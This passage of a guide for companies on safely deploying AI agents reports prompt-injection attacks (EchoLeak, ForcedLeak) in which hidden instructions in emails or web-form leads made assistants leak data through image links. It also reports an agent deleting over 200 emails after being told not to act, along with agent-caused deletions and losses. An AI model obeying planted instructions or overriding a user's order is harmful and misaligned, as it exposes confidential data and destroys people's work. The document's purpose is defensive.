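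The detailed results are more useful to a buyer than the ranking. Opus 5.5 had violations in only 3 of 36 runs with confidential fields and planted documents, but in 12 of 18 runs on refunds and orders. GPT-6 Astra had violations in 12 of 36 runs on the first group of tasks and none of 18 on the second. Amazon's Nova Pro was among the four models with the fewest violations, but did the job correctly in only 30 of 122 runs. A company that buys the model ranked safest could end up with one that does hardly any work, or one that often has violations on the task the company bought it for.

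### Two flaws that let outsiders reach company data

Researchers have shown that prompt injection works against products that companies use every day. In January 2025 Aim Labs found a flaw, which it named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. An attacker only had to send the employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's software then loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without anyone clicking on anything.

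According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Copilot could not send email in this attack. An agent that can read and draft email but not send it may still leak data through the screen that displays the draft, so a company has to block outside images and links there too.

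Noma Security found a similar flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, and called it ForcedLeak. The flaw could have exposed CRM data and had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce had fixed it by 8 September 2025. Agents can now send output only to web addresses on an approved list. Salesforce also had to regain control of an expired web domain that attackers could have used, so somebody has to keep such a list up to date.

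The Hacker News (2025) passed on advice to search existing sales leads for submissions with unusual instructions. Leads often come from a form on the company's website, so outsiders' text can sit in the CRM for months before an agent reads it. Keeping the agent away from incoming email wouldn't protect against instructions in that text.

Both suppliers fixed the flaws found, but they can't promise that there are no others. Reddy and Gujral recommend marking outside text so that the model treats it as information and never as instructions, filtering inputs and outputs, and giving the assistant less access. Marking and filtering make an attack less likely to succeed, but only reducing access limits what an attacker can take if it does.

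### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, to her main inbox after it had worked well for weeks on a less important test inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). It deleted more than 200 emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

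Yue suspected that her main inbox was too big. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the task triggered context compaction, in which the software compresses a long session because the model can't take in any more text. The compression may have removed her order to wait. The account is based on her own posts, and the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry says only that the agent "reportedly tried to delete" the emails.

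If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete, it wouldn't have mattered whether the agent retained the instruction. Her weeks of good results came from a small inbox, so they didn't show what would happen in a large one. The example company also lets two people switch off the agent's account from a phone, and they test this once a quarter.

### How common agents and accidents are

Many surveys cover agents in 2026, but their figures are weak evidence. Claw Times reports that a Cloud Security Alliance survey from April found that 65% of organisations had suffered at least one security incident caused by AI agents in the past year. If that is right, at least 65% of those surveyed had agents at work. The reported consequences included exposed data (61%) and financial losses (35%). Token Security, a security company, helped with the research, and organisations that have had an incident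 may be more willing to answer. Agents that handle money are probably much less common, since finance and accounting made up only 4% of the activity in the Anthropic data described in the first section.

Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the security company Cyera, counted 188 cases in which AI systems harmed an organisation with no attacker involved. They started from 7,246 public records dated between September 2023 and May 2026, used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort them, and reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 relevant cases, including the 188.

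The three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, but their sum, 218, matches neither of the study's totals. Elsewhere the study gives 18 incidents for what seems to be the category of 22. Some examples are single posts by GitHub users, and the study lists the cause of one as unclear. Another example is a leak of customer data from Sears Home Services, which looks more like the result of a badly configured database than of an agent's action. Cyera also sells a product for this problem, Agent Guardian, and promotes it in *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026).

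The true number of incidents may be many times larger than 188, because companies have good reasons to keep such accidents quiet. The count can't give a risk per agent, since nobody knows how many agents were running, so the incidents are more useful as examples. Of the 188, 65 involve deletions or destroyed code, mostly by coding agents, and 19 involve financial harm. In three of those 19, software stuck in a loop ran up a bill of $47,000, so an agent needs a cap on its own running costs as well as on what it can pay out.

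### What the agent may do

The table sets out the example company's permissions. They follow the principle that the agent may take an action on its own if someone can undo it, within limits that software enforces.

| Action | What the agent may do alone | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open the record of the customer or supplier the task concerns | The CRM blocks other records and bulk exports |
| Draft | Prepare emails, credit notes and payments | No person needed yet; the screen blocks outside images and links |
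| Change a record | Add notes, correct a delivery instruction, issue small credit notes | The system keeps the old value and a person samples changes the next day; a person approves changes to bank details, contact details or payment terms first |
| Send | Send standard emails to the address on file | 30-minute delay and an automatic check; a person approves anything else first |
| Pay | Nothing | A person who didn't create the payment approves it; two people above €10,000 |
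| Delete | Nothing | A person approves, and the record stays recoverable for 30 days |

#### Least privilege and a separate identity

Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs, has to apply to each task, because across all its tasks the agent needs access to almost everything. When a customer writes in about a duplicate bill, software matches her email address to a customer number and gives the agent access to only that record until the task ends. If the agent then receives a convincing request for another customer's address, it cannot look it up.

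The agent also has its own account in each system, which is required for the audit trail and lets an administrator shut the agent off without locking out a clerk. But a separate account may let the agent see salaries that a junior employee can't, and the employee can then get them by asking the agent. Halamish and Tokarev therefore recommend that an agent never exceed the permissions of the person it works for. At the example company, a request succeeds only if both the agent and the employee who asked have the right to make it. When an incoming email starts the task, no employee has asked, so the agent gets only the permissions in the table.

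Splitting the work between two models gives further protection. One reads the email and can only fill in a form with a customer number, an invoice number and a type of request chosen from a list. The other has access to the records but sees only the form, so an attacker's instructions in the email can't reach it. False claims still can, because the form may contain a wrong invoice number.

#### Delayed sending

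Nobody can recall an email once it has reached another company, so the agent's standard emails wait 30 minutes before they are sent. During this time, software checks that the recipient's address is the one on file and that the text contains no other customer's name or account number. If the agent queues more than 50 emails in an hour, the whole queue stops until a person has looked at it. The delay would achieve little without these checks, because nobody watches an outbox for half an hour.

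#### Changed bank details and payments

When an email asks to change a supplier's bank details, an employee phones the supplier on a number that was on file before the request arrived, because replying to the email or calling the number in its signature may reach a fraudster. The agent can't change a supplier's phone number. Otherwise a fraudster could have the number updated in March and the bank account in April, and the employee would call the fraudster to check the change.

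If 60 suppliers change their details each year and each call takes 12 minutes, the calls take 12 hours a year and cost €480. They are the cheapest safeguard in this section and the most likely to stop a €400,000 fraud.

The company follows the old bookkeeping rule that nobody both creates and approves a payment. The agent creates the payment, and an employee approves it in the banking system, where the agent has no login. A clerk who told the agent to prepare the payment counts as its creator and can't approve it. Another AI agent can't approve it either, because a misleading invoice might lead both agents to make the same mistake.

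### Limits that bound the loss

The agent may issue credit notes of up to €500 each and no more than 20 a day. The most it can give away in a day is therefore:

€500 × 20 = €10,000

The limit applies whatever the cause, whether an error, an injected instruction or a software fault, so nobody has to estimate how likely each one is. The agent normally issues eight credit notes a day of about €80 each, or about €640 in total, so the limit leaves plenty of room for busy days.

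The invoicing system has to enforce the limit on credit notes, because a limit in the agent's instructions can fail, as Yue's order to wait did. The system should count credit notes over any 24 hours. If the count restarts at midnight, the agent could issue 20 just before and 20 just after, and the company could lose €20,000 within minutes. If the company runs a second agent with its own allowance, the total possible loss doubles.

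The €10,000 limit on losses is per day, so the total can grow until someone notices the error. It could reach €50,000 over five working days, or €70,000 over a full week if the agent works at weekends. An employee therefore checks the previous day's credit notes each morning. A credit note can only reduce a customer's next invoice, and any refund to a bank account goes through the payment check, so the employee has time to cancel a wrong credit note before it costs the company anything.

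The company should also limit how many customer records the agent can open each day. If there are 20,000 records and the limit is 150 a day, someone who took control of the agent would need over four months to copy them all. Even one leaked record is unacceptable, though, so this limit supplements the rule that ties each task to one customer.

Companies have to work out these numbers for themselves. Even US banks get little help, because their regulators' new guidance on models, SR 26-2, excludes agents.

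### Hard limits or approval of each action

Approving 200 actions each working day would take two full-time reviewers, and fatigue would soon lead them to approve many actions without checking them properly. The company therefore has to choose which actions a person reviews.

A person already checks the 40 daily actions on supplier invoices. Of the other 160, about 125 read records or prepare drafts, 20 send standard emails, 10 change a customer record or issue a credit note, and 5 send emails that don't fit a standard text, such as a reply to a complaint. A person therefore approves 45 actions, which takes three hours and 45 minutes.

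There is a strong case for letting the agent act within hard limits where mistakes are small and reversible. The company issues 2,000 credit notes a year. Approving each one first would take 167 hours and cost about €6,700. If 1% are wrong by an average of €80, the errors cost €1,600, and catching 60% of them would save €960. The approvals would pay for themselves only if they also prevented a full €10,000 loss more than about once every two years, so reading through a list the next morning is a better use of the time.

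The same arithmetic gives the opposite answer for bank details. The calls cost €480 a year, so if they would stop a €400,000 fraud, they are worth making even when the chance of such a fraud is only about 1 in 800 a year.

The arithmetic leaves out harm that nobody foresaw when setting the limits. Suppose a bakery asks whether it can keep using an oven that smells of gas, and the agent replies that the smell is normal. The email costs nothing, goes to the right address and contains nobody else's data, so it stays within every limit in this section. A reviewer would probably stop it. The company therefore lets the agent send only standard texts without review and has a person approve every other email, even though most of them turn out to be fine.

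A company can gradually reduce its review of an agent that performs well. At first, a person approves every credit note. If the first 300 contain no errors, which takes about two months, the true error rate is probably below 1% and the company can switch to the morning check. Each new model version goes through the same process. A good record with credit notes doesn't justify letting the agent make payments, because it doesn't show how the agent would handle fraudsters, who had no reason to target it before.

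### Who bears the loss

The company that runs the agent is usually the first to pay for its mistakes. If the company emails a customer a promise of a refund, the customer will expect it to keep that promise, whether a clerk or a program wrote the email. If the company pays a fraudster, it still owes the real supplier, and the bank may refuse a refund because the payment came from the company's account with the proper approval.

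The company can try to recover money from the agent's supplier, but software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to a year's fees or less. They may also exclude losses caused by the customer's settings, such as an account with too many permissions. Insurance may cover some of the rest. Computer crime policies often have a lower limit for payments made because of deception, and some pay only if the company confirmed changes to bank details by phone.

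Suppose the example company loses €400,000 to a fraudster. It pays its agent's supplier €30,000 a year, and the supplier's liability is capped at that amount. The company's insurance covers up to €100,000 for this kind of fraud.

| Who pays | If everyone pays in full | If the supplier isn't at fault | If the company also skipped the phone call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's supplier | €30,000 | €0 | €0 |
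| Insurer | €100,000 | €100,000 | €0 |
| Example company | €270,000 | €300,000 | €400,000 |

Even in the best case, the company bears two-thirds of the loss. Before the agent goes live, the company should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers payments and promises made by software. A policy written to cover fraudsters deceiving employees may not clearly apply when a fraudster deceives a program. The company should also ask which checks the insurer requires and keep records proving it carried them out. If the answer is unclear, the company should assume it has no cover and limit the agent's potential losses to an amount it can afford to pay itself.
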